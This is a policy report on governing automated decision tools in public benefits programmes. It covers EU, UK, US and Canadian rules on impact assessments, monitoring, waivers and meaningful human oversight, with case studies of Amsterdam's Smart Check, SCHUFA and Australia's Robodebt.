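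The July 2026 amendments let agencies reuse parts of the impact assessment they already must write under data protection law, and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire. This should save work, but it may also encourage form-filling, because a data protection assessment of the same tool may barely cover whether a family can pay the rent while officials check its claim. Article 27 requires the agency to notify the regulator, but not to wait for its approval.

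### When the European duties start

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, which includes those for public benefits. The new date applies to Article 27 and to Article 26, which contains the everyday duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. The EU cited delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that several member states still hadn't appointed their authorities.

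If a system was in use before the new start date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches its fraud tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without an Article 27 assessment, while one that launches in mid-December needs the assessment first. This gives agencies a reason to rush launches and to put off major redesigns, even those that would make a tool fairer. The extension can also cover copies that agencies start using after the start date, as long as the vendor put the first unit of the same type and model on the market before that date and hasn't changed the design.

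It is less clear when registration begins to matter. Under Article 49, public authorities must register their use of most listed high-risk systems in an EU database before they start using them, with a non-public section for policing, migration and border control. This article is outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the most natural reading is that the duty exists but applies to almost nothing before then. Data protection law already requires an impact assessment for most tools of this kind.

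### A gate that worked late: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Mindful of the recent childcare benefits scandal, Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud model properly. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), with the city's cooperation.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam decided which welfare applications to investigate more closely. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check would choose better, so that fewer honest applicants came under suspicion. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age and tried to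 avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It also consulted experts, paid the consultancy Deloitte for a review and asked the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, for its opinion. The council opposed the project, but the city continued with it.

In the first bias tests, the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, even though nationality was not an input. The team reweighted the training data so that past cases in which officials had found errors by people of non-Western nationality counted for less and comparable Western cases counted for more. After that, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Based on these results, the city began a pilot with real applications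 in 2023.

The results did not carry over to live use, where the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that warranted it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project, which had cost roughly half a million euros.

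This is good evidence for testing a tool in live use and comparing it with the staff it would replace. The laboratory results had justified going ahead, and only the pilot showed that they were wrong. It was just as important that someone had the authority to stop and was willing to write off the money. The national tax authority ran its model for seven years before shutting it down.

The earlier gates worked less well. The agency chose inputs carefully, corrected for bias, took outside advice and got a favourable result on an accuracy test, but none of this showed what would happen. The one body that said no at the start had only an advisory role. The bias correction shows a limit of bias testing, since equalising errors between two groups does not guarantee equality between men and women, or on next year's applications. Some of the pilot's applicants also went through investigations they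 would otherwise have avoided, which is a real burden on people who need money for food.

Stopping the model did not make the old process fair either. The city went back to relying on caseworkers' judgment, but the model had learned whom to flag from the past decisions of caseworkers and investigators. The human process is worth testing for bias in the same way, which agencies rarely do.

Critics could conclude from Smart Check that cities shouldn't build such models at all, and supporters could conclude that the method worked as intended. One case can't settle this, partly because Amsterdam was unusually open and had unusually strong political reasons to be careful. But it does show that an agency shouldn't treat a pilot as a formality. Without a proper bias test, the pilot would have exposed people to the same investigations, and the city would have learned much less. The American exemption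 for pilots, which requires the minimum practices only where practicable, is therefore risky for a tool like this one.

### Monitoring and the duty to stop

Once a tool is running, the programme's managers have to keep checking it. OMB requires periodic testing and human review, where feasible, to catch changes in the system, the data or the way people use it. Staff who operate the tool need regular training specific to it. People affected by its decisions should, where appropriate, be able to get a timely human review and to appeal. The agency should also offer the public a way to comment. High-impact uses also need suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.

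The Canadian draft is more specific about records. Departments should record client complaints, unexpected effects and overrides (cases in which staff departed from the system's output), and they must use these records to find and correct problems. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, manage its input data, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. Agencies must also tell people when they use such a system to help make decisions about them.

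The easiest records to collect about a fraud tool are incomplete. If officials check only the claims it flags, the agency learns how many flags were wrong but not how much fraud the tool missed. Complaints are incomplete too, because the people least able to cope with a stopped payment are often the least likely to complain. Checking a small random sample of unflagged claims would help the agency estimate the missed fraud, and could also show whether the tool flags some groups too rarely and others too often.

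The strongest American rule requires an agency to "safely discontinue" the AI function if a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to put the practices in place. It also requires them to have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and to stop using the system if they can't properly reduce the risk. In the EU, users of a high-risk system must suspend it when they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the summary of Article 26 in Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). The monitoring provisions in Canada's draft call for "corrective actions" but don't specify when a department should switch a system off.

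An agency's duty to stop using a failing system is hard to meet without a fallback. An agency that has used its fraud tool to justify cutting half its checking staff can't easily return to manual checks, and its managers will know this when they decide whether a result is bad enough to stop using the tool. The launch approval should include a plan for running the programme without the tool, and the agency should practise the plan occasionally, as hospitals practise for power cuts.

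### Waivers

A US agency can also keep a non-compliant system running if its Chief AI Officer waives one or more of the minimum practices for that system after a written risk assessment. The officer has to conclude that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Both grounds can be reasonable. If a hurricane is two days away and a new flood model has passed most of its tests, people could die if the agency holds the model back to finish the paperwork. A good case for the fraud tool is much harder to imagine, since the agency can process claims without it. But OMB doesn't define "unacceptable" or "critical", and an agency with a huge backlog might argue that both words apply.

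The memorandum limits waivers mainly by requiring agencies to disclose them. The Chief AI Officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days with the evidence, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency publishes a summary with its justification as far as the law allows, and must reassess the waiver if circumstances change significantly. However, no outside body has to approve the waiver, and the officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, can renew it any number of times. If waivers expired on a fixed date and OMB had to approve any renewal, agencies would keep their flexibility in emergencies, but it would be harder for a temporary exception to become permanent.

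### Approval when the model keeps changing

All of this assumes that the agency is still running the system it approved, which is often untrue of purchased AI. GAO found that agencies often buy AI as a continuing service and that developers constantly update their products. Even if the vendor changes nothing, a model can become less reliable as current conditions diverge from those reflected in its training data, a problem called model drift. For example, a fraud model trained before a rise in rents might start to flag ordinary housing costs as suspicious.

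Officials on the US Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that the traditional pattern of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't reflect how AI works. Approval has the same problem, because an impact assessment signed in January covers the January version, and by June the agency may have a different model under the same product name.

The rules require reassessment after some changes. OMB calls a change a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This definition sensibly focuses on a change's effects rather than its size, but it is partly circular, because an agency can't know whether an update has made its old evaluation misleading until it evaluates the new version. In Canada, departments review their impact assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change.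 A vendor's update could shift errors from one group of claimants to another without changing either.

An agency should test its system after every update but do the full assessment only when an update changes the results. GSA does something like this for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several generative models. Its staff run performance tests on leading models and compare the results over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. A benefits agency could keep a confidential set of past claims with carefully checked answers, run each new version on it, and compare the false alarms for each group. The update would go ahead if the differences stayed within limits the agency set at launch, and otherwise would go back to the official who accepted the original risk.

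This works only if the contract requires the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available during testing. Vendors may refuse, because supporting old versions costs money and delaying updates can leave security flaws unfixed. The test set also becomes outdated, so the agency has to keep adding recent claims. Even so, a few days of automated testing after each update costs far less than a new impact assessment and is far safer than relying on the old one.

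Agencies could also learn from each other which contract terms vendors will accept. GAO found that the four agencies whose purchases it studied weren't yet systematically collecting such lessons. It recommended that they require their staff to do so, and all four agreed.

### Retiring the tool

Retirement gets the least attention of any stage. Australia's technical standard asks agencies to make a decommissioning plan, shut the system down and complete the documentation. M-25-22 tells US agencies to work with the vendor on rights and data once they decide not to extend a contract. Otherwise, the vendor might keep claimants' records, or the agency might lose its own.

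The programme's managers normally decide when to retire a tool, and they need to know where its outputs went. Switching off a fraud model doesn't remove its old scores from case files or other departments' systems. In the Dutch case, officials had passed scores to fraud investigators, so a claimant could have remained under suspicion after the model was gone. Under a proper shutdown plan, the agency would trace those copies, tell the recipients to stop using them, and reopen any decisions that still depend on them.

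The agency also has to keep enough evidence for people to challenge what the tool did. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs, which applies unless other laws require longer, is far too short for this. The dispute over the Dutch tax authority's letters to parents was still going on in 2026, years after the authority had stopped their benefits. For a benefits tool, the agency should keep the model version, the inputs and the official's reasons for at least as long as a claimant can appeal or the state can demand money back.

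## What counts as human oversight in law?

The law deals with human oversight in two ways. Some rules, such as those in the EU AI Act, require organisations to have people who can supervise a system and intervene. Others, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so regulators and courts must judge whether a person really took part.

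An agency can comply with the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still break the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Suppose its fraud tool stops payments by itself while a trained official watches a dashboard and can switch the tool off. That may well be adequate oversight under the AI Act, but the agency could be in breach of the GDPR because no person decided to stop any particular family's payment.

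### The EU AI Act: being able to intervene

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some of the necessary measures into the system and specifies others for the agency to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
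- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

It is odd to require designers to make officials aware of automation bias, because a designer can't make anyone alert. Officials who see the same on-screen warning two hundred times a week will probably stop reading it, although a provider might argue that the warning is enough.

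Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support presumably includes enough time, although the article doesn't mention it. For systems on the Annex III list, both articles apply from December 2027.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to someone's detention in these areas.

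### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would usually need legal authorisation, because claimants have no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent when they need the money. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

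Under EU guidelines from 2018, an agency can't avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign at the end. The guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, rule out "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Reviewers may need to consider data the system never had. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider other information. In one of its examples, an algorithm treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has merely misplaced a comma. In another, an empty address field may look suspicious until a reviewer learns that the person's address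 is protected. An official who sees only the algorithm's inputs could catch the misplaced comma but might not find out why the address was missing.

The guidelines left open what happens when one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant on the basis of such a score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Without that ruling, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it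 under these rules.

The judgment matters for governments because departments share scores. If the Dutch fraud investigators had relied heavily on the tax authority's scores to make significant decisions about people, the scoring itself could have fallen under Article 22. The judgment's application is less clear when one agency both produces the score and acts on it, since the case involved two organisations. But the reasoning seems to apply there too, because an official who almost always follows the score contributes as little to the decision as a lender who does.

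### The UK: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules have been in force since 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision making*, a briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon. Organisations may now generally let a machine make significant decisions alone, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

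The Act also defines a solely automated decision, which EU law leaves to guidelines and courts, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, should take the relevant data into account, and should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The reviewer must also review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because they leave some decisions unchecked, and neither does having designed the system. These criteria could change, because in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

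LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector innovation body and a law firm, points out that human review has two legal roles in the UK. Organisations may have to provide it, and it also determines whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply. The second role creates a bad incentive, because an agency that can describe its reviewer as meaningfully involved no longer owes people the safeguards for solely automated decisions. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or analytics instead of automated decision-making.

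Most of the employers the ICO examined for *Meaningful human involvement* thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated ones. The ICO looked at employers, but a benefits agency has the same reason to choose the convenient label of "decision support". A claimant whose file gets a token review could then have neither a real human decision-maker nor the safeguards meant to make up for not having one.

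### Canada and the United States

The 2023 version of Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision only at risk Levels III and IV. At those levels, the process must also include specific points at which people intervene.

The Government of Canada adopted amendments in June 2025. Its November 2024 draft, which may differ from the adopted wording, keeps this division but gives people more to do. At the lower levels, they help with quality assurance and can override decisions. At the upper levels, they also review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". This is an improvement, because a department could arguably have satisfied the older wording with only a signature.

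The same draft requires departments to explain how officers used the system's output whenever they refuse someone a benefit at Level II or above. This might encourage careful review more than the rule on final decisions does, since few departments would want to report that an officer accepted a recommendation within seconds.

The United States has no general rule that a person must make the final decision. For high-impact AI, OMB requires training so that operators can interpret and act on the output, and a fail-safe to limit serious harm. For the fraud tool, a fail-safe might release a payment automatically if an official hasn't checked the flagged claim within a week. OMB also requires suitable human oversight but doesn't define "suitable", so an agency could have a person approve every output, monitor the system or exercise some looser form of oversight.

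OPM's distinction between independent review and mere ratification comes closer to a test of real involvement. But agencies use it to decide whether a hiring tool is high-impact, so, as in the UK, a convincing account of the human's role can exempt an agency from other safeguards.

### Five tests of real involvement

Despite their differences, these rules and the guidance on them set mostly the same criteria for a reviewer: authority, competence, information, time, and freedom to disagree without penalty.

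Authority means being able to change the outcome. AEPD gives the example of a prison officer handling a parole request that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer can't change the prediction or the judge's decision based on it, so the officer's role doesn't count as human intervention. Competence means knowing both the subject and the system's weaknesses. Information means having the evidence behind the output and being able to get more, such as the reason for a missing address.

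Time is easier to measure. AEPD calculates that a person reviewing 100 reports of 100 pages each in one day would have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute. Nobody can do that, whatever their training or job title.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which is the data protection regulator for EU institutions, describes a Polish case in which human authority existed formally but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

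The EDPS adds that overseers should want to prevent harm, a condition the legal texts barely address. It cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, where staff could in theory stop wrongful debt notices, but internal targets rewarded the number of notices issued and many employees didn't review them properly. A regulator can't easily test an official's intentions, so it would probably learn more by asking for the official's performance targets.

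The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* contains more practical measures. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and do no other tasks while reviewing. They should be able to halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. More than one person should independently check high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing someone's funds. Organisations should record and analyse every override, and periodically test how operators decide without the system.

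The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The EDPS states that it isn't designed for formal compliance assessments, so an agency could satisfy every item and still be breaking the law. The checklist is still more useful to an agency than Article 14, because an outsider can verify a workload limit more easily than an "awareness" of bias.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a caseworker sees a score and a recommendation to reject a benefit claim, and approves the rejection within seconds. This almost certainly fails the time test, and probably the information test too, because the caseworker can't have read the file. The ICO describes a hiring manager who only glances at candidates marked "red" before rejecting them, and treats those rejections as solely automated. If the benefit rejection were treated the same way, the agency would need one of the exceptions under the GDPR, and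 in the UK it would have to give the claimant the safeguards. Under OPM's approach, the system's output would be a principal basis for the decision.

A few seconds can be enough for a very simple check. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a picture shows someone driving with judging whether the driver has committed an offence. A glance would also be enough if the system rejected a form only because the signature was missing. Speed is therefore better evidence of whether staff are checking the system's output than how often they agree with it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the tool was usually right or officers had stopped checking.

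If a system approves claims by itself and a careful, well-trained official reviews every rejection, the approvals are still solely automated. The ICO counts approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a decision with legal effect. Reviewing rejections puts human effort where the harm is most obvious and gives everyone the agency turns down a proper decision-maker, but approvals can also do harm. The system may award a family too little, or too much, in which case they may have to repay the difference years later. An official who reviews only rejections would never see either mistake.

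The arrangement is reasonable if the agency admits that it automates approvals, has the legal authority to do so and gives claimants an easy way to question the amount. It should also check a sample of approvals, since the EDPS recommends that samples include both positive and negative outcomes. Sampling would help the agency find recurring errors, but the unsampled approvals would still be automated decisions.

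The hardest case is an official who can change any outcome but must justify each override in writing. The official has authority, and the written record is valuable. But accepting the system's output takes one click while overriding it may take twenty minutes, which gives an official with forty files to finish a reason to accept it.

The requirement also makes officials more likely to follow the score, because a number looks more objective than their own reasons. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership skills but sees that an algorithm has scored them 9. The interviewer may start to doubt their own judgment, which is harder to put into words.

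An official's freedom to disagree with the system depends on how the agency handles the reasons officials give for overriding it. The official's involvement should qualify as meaningful if a one-sentence reason is enough, the time spent writing it counts towards the official's workload, and the agency uses the reasons to find faults in the system. It probably doesn't qualify if managers cap the number of overrides or use them to identify difficult employees. The simplest remedy is to require a short reason for agreeing too. Public law usually requires reasons anyway when a decision goes against the claimant, and "the system recommended it" shouldn't be enough.

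### Where the rules leave gaps

The tests work best when there is a single, obvious decision to review, but officials often use scores earlier in the process, to decide whom to investigate or how closely to read a file. The UK Home Office, for example, used a tool to sort visa applications by risk. *When is a decision automated?* recounts that the department, facing a legal challenge, argued that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the department promised to stop using the tool, so no judge ruled on that defence. The defence would be weak if officials gave high-risk applications more scrutiny and refused more of them as a result, even though a person made every final decision.

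The fraud tool has a similar problem because the agency withholds the money before an official opens the file. The ICO says that automatically freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, and withholding a benefit that a family needs for rent looks much the same. On that view, the hold is a separate decision that no human took part in, even if an official carefully reviews the case three weeks later.

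Canada's rule could also allow the hold without a human decision, but for a different reason. The directive covers systems that make one decision in a series, but at Levels III and IV it requires a human only for the final one. The draft would also require "clearly defined human involvement" during the process, which might help, depending on where the department puts that involvement. An agency could avoid this problem itself by continuing to pay each flagged claim until an official has looked at it.

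The EDPS suggests a broader remedy for scores that determine the outcome. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly. The agency would then have to show that its officials affect the decisions. This is advice, however, and the EDPS makes clear that the paper doesn't interpret the law.

Legislators have mostly kept to narrower rules. EPIC, a US privacy group, objected in its comments on the ICO's draft that guidance limited to consequential decisions without meaningful human involvement covers an "extremely narrow area". California's SB 1248 would have barred decisions based solely on automation, but it failed in 2026. Its effect would have depended largely on how courts read "solely". If a quick signature were enough to avoid the ban, agencies could have kept their systems unchanged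 and added a person to click "approve". A rule based on how strongly an automated score shapes the outcome, as in the SCHUFA judgment, is harder to evade in this way, though an agency and a claimant may disagree about how strong the influence was.

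## Why keep people in charge of a system that outperforms them?

The rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that letting an official overrule a system will improve its decisions, or at least not make them worse. That is doubtful if the system makes fewer mistakes than the official. For example, a tired caseworker who thinks a file looks odd could deny a family money that the system would have correctly paid.

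### The case against intervening

Suppose a tool decides 100,000 benefit claims and gets 2% of them wrong, while staff working alone would get 5% wrong. The agency has officials check every decision, and they catch 90% of the tool's errors and wrongly reverse only 2% of its correct decisions. They fix 1,800 decisions and spoil 1,960, so the agency pays for checks that make the result slightly worse. If a new version halves the tool's error rate and the officials' catch and reversal rates stay the same, they fix 900 decisions and spoil 1,980. Overriding yes-or-no decisions reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which gets harder as the tool improves because there are fewer errors to find.

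The best-known evidence that a model could beat officials at a decision like this comes from bail decisions. New York City judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and at the time of the study state law required them to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on the city's cases from 2008 to 2013. In their simulations, it could cut crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released didn't return to court.

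These comparisons are difficult because nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have missed a hearing if they had been released. The researchers partly got round this by comparing judges who see similar cases but differ in leniency. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the outcomes. The model still did better. This was a simulation, however, and judges who receive an algorithm's advice don't have to take it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of real bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though the other 10% did better.

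In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) makes the fullest argument against requiring a person to decide. Huq considers high-volume decisions, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail, for which the state has enough past data to make predictions. Because people choose the data and the goal for every predictive tool, Huq thinks a right to a human decision means something only if a person must exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone. Huq finds no sufficient justification for such a right in overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the state's duty to act on reasons, or the wider effects on society.

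One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer defective pipes. Another example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. After the US Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. This example is weaker, because greater variation doesn't show that judges made more mistakes, and consistent sentences can be consistently too harsh.

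Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Adam-Prassl (2026), a critic of automation, accepts part of the diagnosis. *The Right to a Human Decision* concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed at everything it was meant to do, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, but it supports other legal mechanisms that would give people more agency.

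The case against keeping people in charge is very hard to answer if the only aim is to make fewer mistakes and the system has been shown to make fewer than people do. Critics of this case mostly dispute one of those two conditions.

### What a good average can hide

A system that outperforms staff overall may still do worse than staff for some people. Suppose the tool with the 2% error rate gets 12% of claims wrong for one claimant in twenty, perhaps those with irregular work, and about 1.5% wrong for everyone else. If staff get 5% of claims wrong for every group, the people with irregular work would be better off with staff.

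A tool's errors also spread more widely than a caseworker's. If one of forty caseworkers misunderstands a rule about rent, roughly one in forty of the affected claimants suffers, whereas all of them suffer if the tool applies the rule wrongly. Huq points out that central control also makes correction easier, since an agency can fix one tool more readily than it can change the habits of a whole workforce. Both points make it important to find the flaw quickly, but an official who sees claims one at a time is badly placed to do that. A high error rate in seasonal workers' claims shows up in a table of results by group, but probably not in any single file.

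This reply therefore supports testing and monitoring the whole system, and sending some claims to staff where staff do better, but not having a person approve every output. The reply also gets weaker as the system's performance improves, provided the agency measures performance separately for each group.

The need for human oversight never quite disappears, because a model can become less accurate as conditions change, a problem known as model drift. After a large employer collapses, for instance, last year's error rate is a poor guide to how well the system will handle this month's claims. Caseworkers who talk to claimants may be the first to notice, so it is worth keeping some of them on casework and letting them report problems.

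### Who answers for the decision

Legislatures give office-holders powers such as stopping a benefit, and courts, auditors and elected politicians can question these office-holders and sometimes remove them. Nobody can hold a model to account in this way, however accurate it is, because it has no post to lose and punishing it would be meaningless.

Accountability doesn't require an official to make every decision. Ministers have long answered for thousands of decisions by clerks they have never met, and a senior official could answer for a tool in much the same way if the legislature has authorised automated decisions. That official would need to know what rule the system applies, have good grounds for thinking the rule lawful, and be able to stop the system. Having a junior caseworker sign each output is a poor substitute, and can even make accountability worse by giving senior officials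 someone to blame who had no real chance of preventing the error.

Some courts have nevertheless required a person to decide individual cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community. A judge has to make that decision, even if the score predicts reoffending better than the judge.

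Better performance doesn't weaken this reply. An error rate measures how well a system predicts an outcome or applies a rule, but it doesn't show whether the agency had any right to apply that rule.

### Reasons, and someone to hear an objection

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Even a system with a very low error rate will wrongly flag some people, and each of them can reasonably ask to be heard.

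Huq answers that the people who appeal won't necessarily be those with good grounds. Wealth, education and social class probably predict who appeals, and some people whom the system correctly refused will persuade an official to reverse the decision. Huq also argues that many benefits depend on a fixed list of facts, so a claimant's further reasons may be legally irrelevant, and that if the tool lacks a fact that matters, the agency should add it for everybody instead of correcting decisions only for the few who complain.

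The point about who appeals is serious, but agencies can make objecting easier, and when an objection succeeds they can look for other people with the same problem. The point about fixed rules doesn't fit Taylor's case, because her record was wrong and correcting it required no new moral argument. The person a record describes is often best placed to notice such an error. An agency also has to learn that something is missing before it can fix the tool, and objections are one way to find out. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose wider faults. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to controls on the whole system, which seems the better position.

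It is less clear now than in 2020 whether a human has to hear the objection. A general-purpose model can read a letter of complaint, ask for the missing payslip and write a page of reasons. Some claimants may prefer it. Huq suggests that explaining your life to a powerful stranger in a hurry can be more humiliating than dealing with a machine, and that an automated interface might reduce the stigma of claiming welfare.

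Written reasons are valuable, however, only if they are the actual reasons for the decision and somebody takes responsibility for them. Nevada's unemployment agency planned a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes a stated aim of cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign or revise it, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. A referee can check in five minutes that a ruling reads well, but can hardly weigh the evidence from a disputed hearing, so a claimant who appealed would be arguing against reasons that no official had worked out.

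As systems improve, fewer objections should succeed, and machines may handle more of the routine ones. Claimants whose cases don't fit the rules will still need somebody with the authority to make an exception or admit that a rule is wrong. This requires people to review individual cases, but only when someone asks them to or the case is plainly unusual.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody is accountable for a rule and nobody with power listens to objections. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. If the annual figure didn't match what the person had reported, and they hadn't supplied fortnightly details, the system divided the annual income evenly between fortnights and treated the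 result as their actual earnings.

For example, a student might claim a benefit while out of work for the first half of the year, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the second half. The student owes nothing, but the calculation spreads the annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so it shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. Casual and seasonal workers, who are common among benefit claimants, were the most likely to have incomes like this.

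Before Robodebt, staff sometimes averaged incomes, though usually as a last resort. An officer would examine a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work. The system sent a letter and left the recipient to disprove the discrepancy, often with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't respond, the system could calculate a debt from their averaged income. The department went from starting about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Early letters directed people to a website and omitted the telephone number of the team that could help them.

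In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, that a debt raised this way was invalid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to repay the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

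In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way didn't comply with the legislation, but the proposal to cabinet gave no hint of this. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and the commission was confident that these weren't the only such deaths.

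Some people got a fair hearing by appealing to a tribunal, and from 2017 some of its members ruled that averaging income couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal to a higher court would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. So the right to be heard helped only the people who used it, much as Huq would predict. The remedy is to make such rulings affect other people's cases too, for example by requiring an agency that loses one either to appeal or to stop applying the rule.

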